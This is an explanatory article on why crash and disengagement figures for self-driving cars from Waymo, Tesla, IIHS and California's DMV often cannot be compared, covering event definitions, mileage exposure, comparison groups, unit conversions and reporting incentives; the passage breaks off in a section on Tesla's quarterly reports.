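# Incommensurable safety metrics: why published safety figures for self-driving cars and other learning systems often cannot be compared

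## How a safety rate is built

A safety rate is a count of harmful events divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Makers of self-driving cars publish crashes per million miles, and researchers who test language models publish the share of attacks that made a model misbehave. People mostly use these figures to compare one company's machine with another's, or a machine with a human. But publishers differ in what they count and what they divide by, so two figures in the same unit may describe different things.

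A learning system gets its behaviour from training on data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote, and its behaviour changes each time the developer trains a new version. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, is a learning system. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, describes a neural network at the core of FSD that learns to imitate good human driving. A crash rate calculated over two years covers several versions, some of which may no longer run on any car. A new version can also change where people use the system. Highways made up 68% of FSD miles in North America in 2024 and 63% in 2025 (on cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer), and Tesla attributes the drop to version 13, released at the end of 2024. The 2025 figures therefore cover newer software on a more complicated mix of roads.

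### The parts of the figure

A 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, is a good example. It compared driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo's cars had 64 police-reportable crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles. Dividing crashes by miles gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, the rates published by Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, which is the reduction IIHS reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

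The figure of 64 depends on an event definition, the rule for which occurrences count. IIHS began with 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and judged that 22% of them were likely serious enough for a police report, according to Carrier Management (2026). That left 89 crashes with Waymo vehicles, 50 with vehicles from Cruise (then General Motors' robotaxi unit), 10 with vehicles from Amazon's Zoox and 10 with vehicles from other companies. A human was supervising in 25 of Waymo's 89, which leaves the 64. If IIHS had kept all 736 crashes, the total across companies would have been more than four times as large.

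Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an event to occur. For cars it is usually measured in miles, though hours and trips are equally valid and can reverse a ranking. IIHS could not give a rate for Cruise or Zoox because only Waymo had published enough mileage. The mileage also has to cover the same driving as the crashes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) breaks this rule when it divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven in California alone, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The paper advises caution in comparing this with the rate for American drivers, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, because its count also includes near misses and software anomalies that police would not record. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the deployment domain, meaning the places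 and conditions in which a system runs, as part of the safety claim, so a crash rate measured on dry city streets applies only to those conditions.

The other rate comes from a comparison group. IIHS used people driving in the same areas and years, and left out interstates and freeways because Waymo did not operate on them at the time. Tesla publishes several comparison groups. In the early 2026 figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), manually driven Teslas went about 2.2 million miles between major collisions if they had active safety features such as automatic braking, and about 855,000 if they lacked them. US drivers as a whole went about 660,000. The same FSD result therefore looks more than three times as good against the national average as against a manually driven Tesla with active safety features. One likely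 reason, according to Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data*, is that the average car on US roads is more than 12 years old.

A safety rate also depends on capture, the process by which events enter the count. Police files miss many minor crashes. Tesla cites a federal estimate that 60% of crashes with property damage only, and 32% of injury crashes, are never reported to the police. Cars that transmit data to their maker can record far more of them, although a crash violent enough to destroy the transmitter may leave no record, as the Office of Senator Markey (2026) objected in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. Capture also involves an attribution window, the time before a crash within which an automated system must have been active for the crash to be attributed to it. Tesla uses a window of five seconds, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds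 in its Standing General Order, the 2021 order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation.

A comparison is matched when both sides use the same event definition and similar exposure. A matched comparison can still be misleading if the two sides capture crashes differently, such as when sensors record one side's crashes and police officers record the other's.

### Units and conversions

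Suppose a fleet has N crashes in M miles. Its rate is N/M, which Waymo gives as incidents per million miles. Upside down, as M/N, the same fact becomes miles per crash, which is Tesla's preferred unit. (Tesla's note on its method accordingly calls miles the numerator and collisions the denominator, which is right for miles per crash and backwards for a rate.) To compare a system with a comparison group, divide one rate by the other:

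- R = the system's crashes per mile ÷ the comparison group's crashes per mile
- "x times safer" or "x times fewer": x = 1 ÷ R
- "y% fewer": y = 100 × (1 − R)

A system that goes 7 times farther between crashes has R = 1/7, or 0.143, which means about 86% fewer crashes per mile. Tesla's headline claim of November 2025 is an example. Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025) reports 715 major collisions with FSD engaged in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one per 5,109,476 miles, against a US average of one per 698,781. These rates are 0.196 and 1.43 crashes per million miles, so R is 0.137. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a Tesla product page, states this as "7x fewer major and minor collisions", which makes sense only if it means one seventh as many.

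Tesla's multiple over the US average can rise even if its system doesn't improve. By early 2026 Tesla had lowered its estimate of the US average from 698,781 miles per collision to about 660,000, and that revision alone would raise the multiple from 7.3 to 7.7.

Waymo states its own results as percentages. Waymo (2026) reported, over more than 220 million driverless miles, 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The formulas put all of these claims side by side:

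| Claim | R | Times as far between crashes | Fewer per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS on Waymo, police-reportable crashes | 0.32 | 3.2 | 68% |
| Waymo, airbag crashes | 0.18 | 5.6 | 82% |
| Tesla, major collisions against the US average | 0.14 | 7.3 | 86% |
| Waymo, serious-injury crashes | 0.06 | 16.7 | 94% |

Side by side is all they are. The arithmetic has removed the difference in unit and left every other difference in place.

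Percentages make differences between large reductions look small. Moving from an 82% reduction to a 94% reduction cuts the remaining rate to a third. Multiples make the same differences look large, which may be why marketing departments like them. The Markey letter quotes Tesla's chief financial officer saying that a car is "10x safer" with FSD, and a chart from chief executive Elon Musk showing "85% less crashes". Ten times safer means 90% fewer crashes, while 85% fewer is 6.7 times safer, so the first multiple is about 50% larger even though the two claims sound interchangeable. The chart also relied on a revised method. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analyst's newsletter, reports that by November 2026 the claim was 9 times fewer major collisions, or 89% fewer.

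Neither form shows how few crashes it may be based on. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human rate, based on about 555,000 miles of driving. At the four-city average rate, human drivers would have roughly two crashes over that distance.

Miles per crash is undefined when there are no crashes. EVwire's *Tesla FSD Supervised is 5.2x safer than manual driving* (2026) reports Tesla's figure of zero collisions in 41.9 million kilometres (26.0 million miles) of European highway driving. That is a rate of 0 collisions per million miles, but calculating miles per collision would mean dividing 26 million by zero, so that figure has no value until a collision occurs.

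### Averaging miles per crash

A more common mistake is to average the miles per crash from different periods instead of dividing total miles by total crashes. Suppose two periods each cover 10 million miles, with one crash per 5 million miles in the earlier period and one per 1 million in the later. The earlier period had 2 crashes and the later one had 10, which makes 12 crashes in 20 million miles, or one per 1.67 million. Averaging the two figures gives one crash per 3 million miles, which overstates the distance between crashes by 80%.

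The cure is to add up the miles, add up the crashes, and divide once. If each period has M miles and D miles per crash, then

pooled miles per crash = (M₁ + M₂) ÷ (M₁/D₁ + M₂/D₂)

which statisticians call a harmonic mean weighted by mileage. Rates are more forgiving. The same two periods had 0.2 and 1.0 crashes per million miles, whose plain average, 0.6, is correct; with unequal mileage the rates need weights, and nothing more.

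How much the mistake matters depends on how far apart the figures are. Fortune (2026) gives Tesla's results for its Autopilot technology as one crash per 6.69 million miles in the second quarter of 2025 and one per 6.36 million in the third. If mileage was equal in both quarters, the right and wrong averages differ by only about 4,000 miles per crash, which is negligible. But equal mileage is a guess. InsideEVs complained in *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More* that Tesla shared only a single statistic each quarter. Without the miles behind each figure, an outsider cannot pool them properly.

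The same arithmetic applies to kinds of road. Motorhead notes that city driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 safety report to 42% in its October 2026 report. To use invented numbers, if a system averaged 10 million miles between crashes on highways and 2 million in cities, and neither rate changed, that shift in mileage would lower its overall figure from 4.1 million miles per crash to 3.7 million.

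### When one figure converts into another

Some figures differ only in how they are expressed. The 68% reduction is the difference between the rates of 1.28 and 4.06, given as a percentage of the higher rate. Similarly, a rate per kilometre can be converted to a rate per mile.

Other figures can be converted only under an assumption, which must be stated. NHTSA publishes crash counts without mileage, so *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimates mileage by interpolating between the cumulative totals that Waymo announces from time to time. The resulting rate is only as accurate as the assumption that the fleet's mileage grew smoothly between announcements. Police crash counts can be adjusted for unreported crashes in a similar way. If the national estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes never reach the police holds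 for the city in question, multiplying the police count by 2.5 gives the total.

The assumption may also be a judgement about individual crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model read companies' crash descriptions and apply a written test of whether a reasonable person would expect a police report. On a set of crashes drawn to match IIHS's, the model marked 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. A disagreement of that size would change a crash rate by about a quarter, which is enough to erase a 10% reduction but not a 68% one.

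The remaining figures, such as Cruise's 50 crashes and Zoox's 10, are incommensurable because the published information offers no way to put them on one scale. Jang therefore compared the mix of crash types instead of rates. That comparison needs no mileage data and can include every operator, but it cannot show which operator crashes more often. Even tows are hard to compare. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, although the automated car is disproportionately the stationary one that gets hit. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage, whereas a person would drive home with the same dent.

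Some safety figures cannot be compared only because companies have not disclosed the necessary data. If Zoox published its mileage for those years, readers could immediately calculate a rate from its ten crashes.

Mileage alone is not enough to compare Tesla's 86% with Waymo's 82%, because the two figures differ in how events were defined, which comparison group was used, and who was driving.

### Who is driving: the SAE levels

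The standard vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road and intervenes when necessary. At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within stated conditions, called its operational design domain, and brings the car to a safe state if something fails. Anyone in the car is a passenger. Level 5 has no limiting conditions. An automated driving system (ADS) is any system from Level 3 to Level 5. FSD (Supervised) is Level 2, and Waymo's system is Level 4.

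The manufacturer assigns a system's automation level based on the role the design gives the human, not on a test, so a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 with a safety driver on board. The levels don't rank systems by skill either. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades.

The level of automation determines whose failures a safety rate counts. A crash under Level 2 is one that neither the software nor the human supervising it prevented, so Tesla's rate measures the two together. Waymo's rate comes from rider-only miles, driven with no human driver in the vehicle, so it measures the software without a driver there to intervene. The distinction is less clear in practice. Tesla has run robotaxis without safety monitors since January 2026, and Motorhead found five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, though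 all five were reported with the automated system engaged.

### Where the American numbers come from

Human benchmarks in the United States combine at least two sources, because the government collects crash and mileage data separately. Tesla, for example, calculates its national average by dividing federal mileage by an estimate of the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes.

| Source | What it records | Mileage |
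|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order (NHTSA) | Crashes within 30 seconds of ADS or Level 2 use; for Level 2, only the more serious ones | None |
| California reports (Department of Motor Vehicles) | Disengagements, meaning switches from automated to manual control during testing | Test miles |
| FARS (Fatality Analysis Reporting System) | Fatal crashes nationwide | None |
| CRSS (Crash Report Sampling System) | A national sample of police-reported crashes | None |
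| CISS (Crash Investigation Sampling System) | A sample of police-reported crashes with at least one passenger vehicle towed | None |
| Federal Highway Administration estimates | Total miles driven by all vehicles each year | Miles only |

The Standing General Order is the only federal source in the table devoted to automation, but its counts need careful interpretation. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes than a company without it because it learns of more of them. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* explains that since June 2025 an operator need not report a crash in which another vehicle hits its car if the damage is under $1,000 and nothing more serious happened. A fall in the count across that date therefore doesn't prove that driving improved. Lin and colleagues note that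 California's regulator describes its reports as records of individual permit holders, not as a comparison between companies.

People use safety rates to compare companies, but they disagree about what makes the comparison fair. One view is that miles between human interventions show how fast a developer is progressing. Tesla holds that a fleet's own telemetry is enough, and calls a comparison within one fleet "the most direct and statistically valid comparison setup". IIHS and Waymo hold that crash rates can be compared if they cover the same kinds of events, the same places and the same years. Others say no crash rate is enough yet, partly because the worst crashes are too rare for narrow confidence intervals. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*, says nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than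 the same trip with a human driver.

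## Disengagement reports as a ranking of self-driving systems

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report every year their disengagements and the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode. The view that miles between human interventions show how fast a developer is progressing developed from this one state's data. The company with the most miles per disengagement appears to have the best software.

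### The case for the metric

Companies had to publish their disengagement figures, which Claims Journal (2020) described as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public. NHTSA's Standing General Order came a year later and lacks mileage, so for years California's reports were the only mandatory source of both the event counts and the mileage needed to calculate a rate. The state also enforced the requirement. In February 2020, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the testing permits of two companies that had filed no reports, according to California DMV (2020).

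The figures can also show one company's progress. Waymo (2019) reported that its miles per disengagement rose from 5,595 in 2017 to 11,017 in 2018, while its California mileage more than tripled. By 2020 the figure was 29,945, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). Cruise went from 1,254 to 28,520 between 2017 and 2020. If a company's test locations, safety-driver training and reporting rule stay the same, a rise that steep probably reflects better software.

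Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data from Autonomous*, treat the disengagement rate as a proxy for a system's reliability, partly because it is often hard to determine who was responsible for a collision. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used past disengagements to fit growth models, which predict how quickly failures in a program will become rarer. They consider the forecasts valuable for planning but argue against extrapolating the trend into a claim about safety. A developer might correctly predict next year's disengagements and still not know how many would have ended in a crash.

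### Rankings and objections

Journalists used the metric mainly to compare companies. A news report on the 2019 data, *California's self-driving car companies cover 2.9 million miles in 2019*, said it was "widely used as a yardstick" and often cited as evidence that Waymo led the sector. That year the Chinese technology company Baidu ranked first. TechNode's *Disengagements and the race for self-driving supremacy* (2020) reported that Baidu had overtaken Waymo, and Pandaily's *Chinese Companies Among Best Performers in California DMV’s Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Reports* called Baidu the best performing company. The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* also ranked Baidu first, but put "leader" in quotation marks and warned that safety drivers make subjective decisions.

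The developers objected, including those who had done well. Waymo wrote on Twitter that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its system's capabilities or distinguish it from others. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully indicate whether a vehicle is ready for commercial deployment. Chris Urmson, who was chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora and had led Google's self-driving team, called using the statistics as a measuring stick "misguided" in *Aurora’s 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020). According to LINE Today, Baidu's self-driving arm, Apollo, said that comparing companies this way was "not that meaningful" and that the data was better for following one company over time.

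Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer quoted by Claims Journal, found some of these objections valid and others disingenuous. Waymo is the obvious company to accuse of being disingenuous. Waymo's *Accelerating pace of learning* (2017) offered its disengagement report as one indication of progress, and in 2019 the company wrote that a lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. It rejected the metric a year later, on the day the state published the figures that put Baidu ahead. It is harder to accuse Cruise of objecting because of a poor result, since Vogt published his criticism in January 2020, when Cruise was about to report a 134% increase in its miles per disengagement.

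The DMV never endorsed the rankings, and its 2020 announcement also warned against drawing broad conclusions about the technology from the reports.

### What the definition leaves to the company

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology has failed or when safe operation requires the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car without a driver, it is a deactivation required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. Taking the wheel at the end of a shift is therefore not a disengagement in the legal sense.

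Companies can interpret differently when safety "requires" a takeover. Suppose a cyclist wobbles and the driver takes over, although the car would probably have left enough room. One company could report this as a takeover that safety required, and another could leave it out as a precaution. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* distinguishes true safety interventions, without which there would have been a collision or some other incident, from precautionary ones, in which the driver only feared one. The regulation gives no test for telling them apart. Companies must describe the cause of each disengagement in plain language, but McPherson thought they explained the circumstances poorly, and the descriptions don't cover events that a company left out.

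Even the California DMV has been unclear about how much the disengagement reporting rule covered. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* for abolishing the rule says the rule required reports of "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". But *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, by Waymo engineers (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), notes that California uses "disengagement" more narrowly than Waymo does, for certain safety-relevant disengagements only. The legal text supports the narrower reading.

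A company also chooses which of its miles to drive in California, and the reports cover only those. Waymo drove about 1.45 million autonomous miles there in the 2019 reporting year and 6.1 million in metropolitan Phoenix in calendar 2019, so the reports left out about four fifths of its driving in the two places. Baidu's 108,300 California miles were also a small part of its testing, which Chinese reports put at 1.24 million miles in 13 cities to date. According to Claims Journal, Arizona and Florida became centres of testing partly because they required no such disclosure.

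Several kinds of driving don't count at all:

- **Simulation and private tracks.** Aurora ran more than 735,000 virtual tests a day in 2019, and none of them appear in the reports.
- **Systems below SAE Level 3.** The millions of miles that Tesla's customers drove with its Level 2 features were exempt. The company's whole entry for 2019 was one 12-mile trip around its headquarters, without a disengagement.
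- **Deployment.** Driverless testing is covered, but a company with a deployment permit need not report disengagements from the driving it does under that permit. A bill in the 2023–2024 session of the California Legislature would have extended reporting to deployed cars, but the exemption was still in place in early 2026.

The exemption for deployment means that a company's most mature driving leaves the statistics just as the public starts to ride in its cars.

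### Baidu above Waymo

The table shows six of the companies that filed reports for 2019. Where only mileage and a rate are available, the number of disengagements is calculated from them. Cruise's mileage is its two-year total in Hong and colleagues minus the 2018 figure in The Robot Report. Apple's row comes from VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*.

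| Company | Autonomous miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 108,300 | 6 | 18,050 |
| Waymo | 1.45 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 831,000 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Apple | 7,544 | 64 | 118 |
| Aurora | 13,429 | about 142 | 94 |
| Tesla | 12 | 0 | undefined |

Baidu averaged 37% more miles between disengagements than Waymo, but its four cars drove about one thirteenth as far in total and had only six disengagements. With three more, Baidu would have averaged 12,033 miles per disengagement and ranked below both Waymo and Cruise.

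Chance alone could produce such a lead. At Waymo's rate, Baidu's cars would have averaged 8.2 disengagements over 108,300 miles. If disengagements occur independently and at a constant rate, cars with that average would have six or fewer about 29% of the time. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for Baidu runs from about 8,300 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, which easily includes Waymo's 13,219.

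More miles would narrow the interval, but they would not show what kind of driving the cars had done. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, with its hills and cable cars, while Waymo also tested in suburban Mountain View and on the freeway. Waymo's 8% lead over Cruise is small enough that the difference in roads could explain it. In Chiu's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?*, Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the consultancy Navigant, made the same point about Baidu. He called the metric "essentially worthless" because each company also decides for itself when a driver should take over.

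Baidu's trend is another reason for doubt. In 2018 it had one disengagement every 205 miles, so its figure improved 88-fold in a year. According to TechNode, Baidu attributed this to a rapid expansion of its testing. Better software, easier routes and a stricter idea of what to report could each explain part of the jump, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. Apple's figure improved roughly a hundredfold, from about 872 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 8.5, while the company cut its mileage by 90%. VentureBeat still described Apple's year as a step backward.

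Early results from small programs can be just as erratic. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that Cruise's rate fell from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. Its cars drove less than five miles in that first month, so the starting rate was based on a few events at most. A company's trend is reliable only when the mileage is large and the company has kept its test roads and reporting rule roughly the same. Waymo's rise from 2017 to 2020 is based on large mileage, but outsiders can't check whether its roads and reporting rule stayed the same.

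### Larger samples

One way around Baidu's problem is to compare only companies with many miles. Hong and colleagues did this with reports from December 2017 to November 2019. Out of 34 companies that reported disengagements, they chose four that had tested extensively: Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Their model treats the expected number of disengagements for car *i* on day *t* as

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

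Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the underlying rate of disengagements per thousand miles on that date. The model therefore adjusts for mileage and allows for improvements in the software over time. It has no term for the difficulty of the roads or for how readily safety drivers intervene, so λ₀ reflects both, as well as the quality of the software.

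The study also counts the months in which each car was active. That makes it possible to divide the same disengagements by time in service instead of distance:

| Company | Thousand miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Per 10 active vehicle-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | 1.4 |
| Cruise | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | 0.7 |
| Pony AI | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | 2.4 |
| Zoox | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | 2.1 |

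Waymo had fewer disengagements per mile than Cruise, and Pony AI had far fewer than Zoox. Per vehicle-month, both orders reverse. A Waymo car covered about 1,750 miles in an active month and a Cruise car about 615, which would fit Cruise's cars driving in slow city traffic, though they may also have spent fewer hours on the road. Vehicle-months are a crude measure, since a car that goes out once counts the same as one that runs every day, so the second ranking is no better than the first. But even with hundreds of disengagements and millions of miles, the order depended on the denominator.

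### The safety driver's incentive

During testing, safety drivers can usually best prevent crashes by taking over early, but doing so lowers the company's miles per disengagement. In Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt said that Cruise's drivers sometimes disengaged out of caution or as a courtesy to other road users. Urmson told Claims Journal that measuring companies by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure when deciding whether to take over.

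To use invented numbers, suppose a car meets 20 worrying situations in 100,000 miles, and that two of them would end in a crash if nobody intervened. A cautious driver takes over all 20 times, and the company reports 5,000 miles per disengagement. A bolder driver takes over only five times, including both times it matters, and the company reports 20,000. A third driver is as bold as the second but reacts too late once, so there are four takeovers and a crash. If the automation was still engaged at impact and the company doesn't count the crash as a disengagement, it reports 25,000. The software is identical in all three cases, and the best score goes to the company whose car crashed. (The crash would appear in a separate collision report, which California also required.)

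Choosing easier roads has the same effect without any change in the drivers' behaviour. Vogt said the metric was causing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier environments. Fenwick's *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, a lawyer's commentary, argues that the metric also favours road miles over virtual testing that may teach a developer more. Aurora claimed to have moved to harder environments. Its disengagement rate hardly changed between the two reports, from 11.5 to 10.6 per 1,000 miles, while its cars met about three times as many vehicles and nearly ten times as many pedestrians in a typical mile. If those figures are right, Aurora's system improved considerably even though its rate stayed nearly flat.

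This evidence shows that companies could improve their numbers without improving their cars, but not how many did. Most of the people who described the incentive ran companies that the metric measured, and none named a competitor that had told its drivers to intervene less.

### What would have happened without the takeover

A better question about a disengagement is whether it prevented anything. Waymo tries to answer it with what it calls counterfactual simulation, which Schwall and colleagues, who work there, describe in detail. It has four steps:

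1. Engineers take the car's position, speed and sensor recordings at the moment of the takeover and let the same version of the software continue driving in simulation for a few seconds.
2. They check whether the simulated car would ever occupy the same space as another road user, assuming that everyone else moved as they really did.
3. If so, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision, given human reaction times and the limits of braking and steering.
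4. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact and from what the car hit.

The third step matters because other people react to what the car does. In the paper's example, the software slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and resumes speed. The driver behind never brakes in the recording, so a simple replay would show that driver hitting the slower simulated car, even though a real driver would probably have slowed down too.

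Schwall and colleagues applied this method to the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with operators around Phoenix in 2019, plus 65,000 miles with no one at the wheel. They report 47 contacts of any kind, including minor ones such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Of these, 18 happened on the road and 29 only in simulation. Eight involved an actual or expected airbag deployment, and five of those were simulated. Counting only actual contacts would have left out more than half of the total and most of the serious ones.

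Simulation also showed that a typical disengagement has little to do with danger, since more than 99.9% would not have led to contact. If the 29 simulated contacts were less than 0.1% of disengagements, there were over 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles. Under California's narrower definition, Waymo reported one every 13,219 miles in about the same period. Differences between roads in Phoenix and California are unlikely to explain a gap of more than sixtyfold in the same company's testing. Most of the gap probably comes from which takeovers are counted. At these rates, about 1.6% would count. A competitor with identical cars and drivers that counted 3% would report little more than half as many miles per disengagement.

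Counterfactual simulation largely removes the penalty for caution, because an unnecessary takeover produces no simulated contact and so does not count against the company. It also counts contacts, which are much closer to crashes than disengagements are. But outsiders have to trust Waymo's simulator, whose models of human behaviour are proprietary and each give a single response where real drivers vary. Schwall and colleagues call the results informative but not definitive, and expect that future models may change some outcomes. Two companies with different simulators could disagree about whether the same takeover had prevented a crash, so a ranking based on simulated contacts would need a common model.

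### The end of the reports

The 2018 disengagement reports covered 2.05 million autonomous miles (California DMV, 2019). The last reports, for December 2024 to November 2025, covered more than 9 million (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test*, 2026).

By then the state had already proposed to drop the metric. When the DMV put new rules out for comment in April 2025, companies objected to expanding disengagement reporting. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the companies saw no connection between disengagements and safety, and said they relied on more direct indicators such as collision rates compared with human drivers. The department agreed to remove the requirement. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*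 (2026) records that the department adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026. Companies must now report system failures, immobilized vehicles and hard braking instead, along with their mileage.

The department's main reason was that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate a failure. This is true of disengagements in general, but the old definition was supposed to exclude the routine ones. Either companies had been reporting events the rule didn't require them to report, or the department had overlooked its own definition. In both cases, the published figures were less comparable than people assumed when they used them to rank systems.

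The decision is also a loss for people who used the reports to follow one company over time. Juliussen (2024), in *California DMV Disengagement Report 2023*, compiled nine years of trend data from them. That series ends in November 2025, and the replacement counts of system failures can't extend it because they leave out takeovers that drivers made only as a precaution.

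## The view that a fleet's own telemetry is enough: Tesla's miles per collision

California's disengagement rule never covered the miles Tesla's customers drove. For those miles, Tesla instead publishes the distance its cars travel per collision. It calculates this from telemetry, the data the cars send back to the company, and argues that the result is enough to show that FSD makes driving safer.

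The argument has strengths. Counting airbag deployments doesn't require anyone to judge whether safety was at stake, as companies had to do with disengagements. The car reports each deployment automatically, so the count doesn't depend on a police report or an insurance claim. Tesla counts collisions regardless of who caused them, which Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineering professor who rejects the company's conclusions, calls good practice. The samples are also large enough to limit the effect of chance. Drive Tesla Canada reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD engaged, or one per 5.3 million miles. Chance makes that figure uncertain by about 7% either way, whereas Baidu's figure, based on six disengagements, was uncertain by a factor of two or more.

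Tesla also has a comparison group that few companies can match. Its American customers drive more than 30 billion miles a year by hand, in over three million cars that record collisions the same way. Comparing FSD with those miles keeps the make of car the same and avoids comparing sensor data with police records.

### How Tesla calculates the figure

The method has five steps, which Tesla describes in a note on its website and, for the first two, in its European dossier:

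1. A collision is major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that works only once. It is minor if no such restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.
2. Tesla attributes the collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it.
3. For each way of driving, Tesla divides miles by collisions.
4. For the US average, Tesla divides the federal estimate of all miles driven, about 3.3 trillion a year, by the number of vehicles in tow-away crashes, nearly 5 million. The result is one per 660,000 miles.
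5. The federal data don't separate highways from other roads in a way that matches Tesla's data. Tesla therefore assumes that Americans' crash rates differ between the two in the same proportion as the rates of its own manually driven cars.

Tesla fills in the US average for minor collisions in a similar way:

- US highway rate = US overall rate × (manual Tesla highway rate ÷ manual Tesla overall rate)
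- US minor rate = US major rate × (manual Tesla minor rate ÷ manual Tesla major rate)

So the claim of seven times fewer minor collisions is not independent evidence for the claim about major ones. If the US average for major collisions is wrong by a factor of three, the averages for minor collisions and for highways are wrong by the same factor.

Koopman found a sign that the split is unreliable. Tesla treats its early cars, which lacked active safety features, as a reasonable stand-in for the average American vehicle. Yet off the highway those cars went 776,000 miles between major collisions, while Tesla estimates the US average at 505,000.

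### Eight times or 2.4 times

The figures that Tesla released in early 2026 give three different multiples for the same 5.3 million miles per major collision:

| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| US drivers as a whole | 660,000 | 8.0 |
| Manually driven Teslas without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 |

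The last row comes closest to showing whether switching FSD on makes a Tesla safer, which is what an owner would want to know. The first row mostly reflects factors other than FSD. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features already go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the US average. Teslas using FSD go 2.4 times as far as those, and multiplying the two figures gives FSD's eightfold advantage over the average.

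Tesla's headline claims compare its system with the US average. In July 2026, however, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, compared it with manual driving and claimed only twice as many miles between collisions, in a post quoted in Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. The two kinds of claim are compatible, but they give very different impressions of the system when read separately.

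### Airbags and tow trucks

The "10x safer" claim comes from an older series of quarterly reports. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, Tesla reported one crash per 7.08 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2024 and one per 670,000 miles for the country as a whole, a ratio of 10.6.

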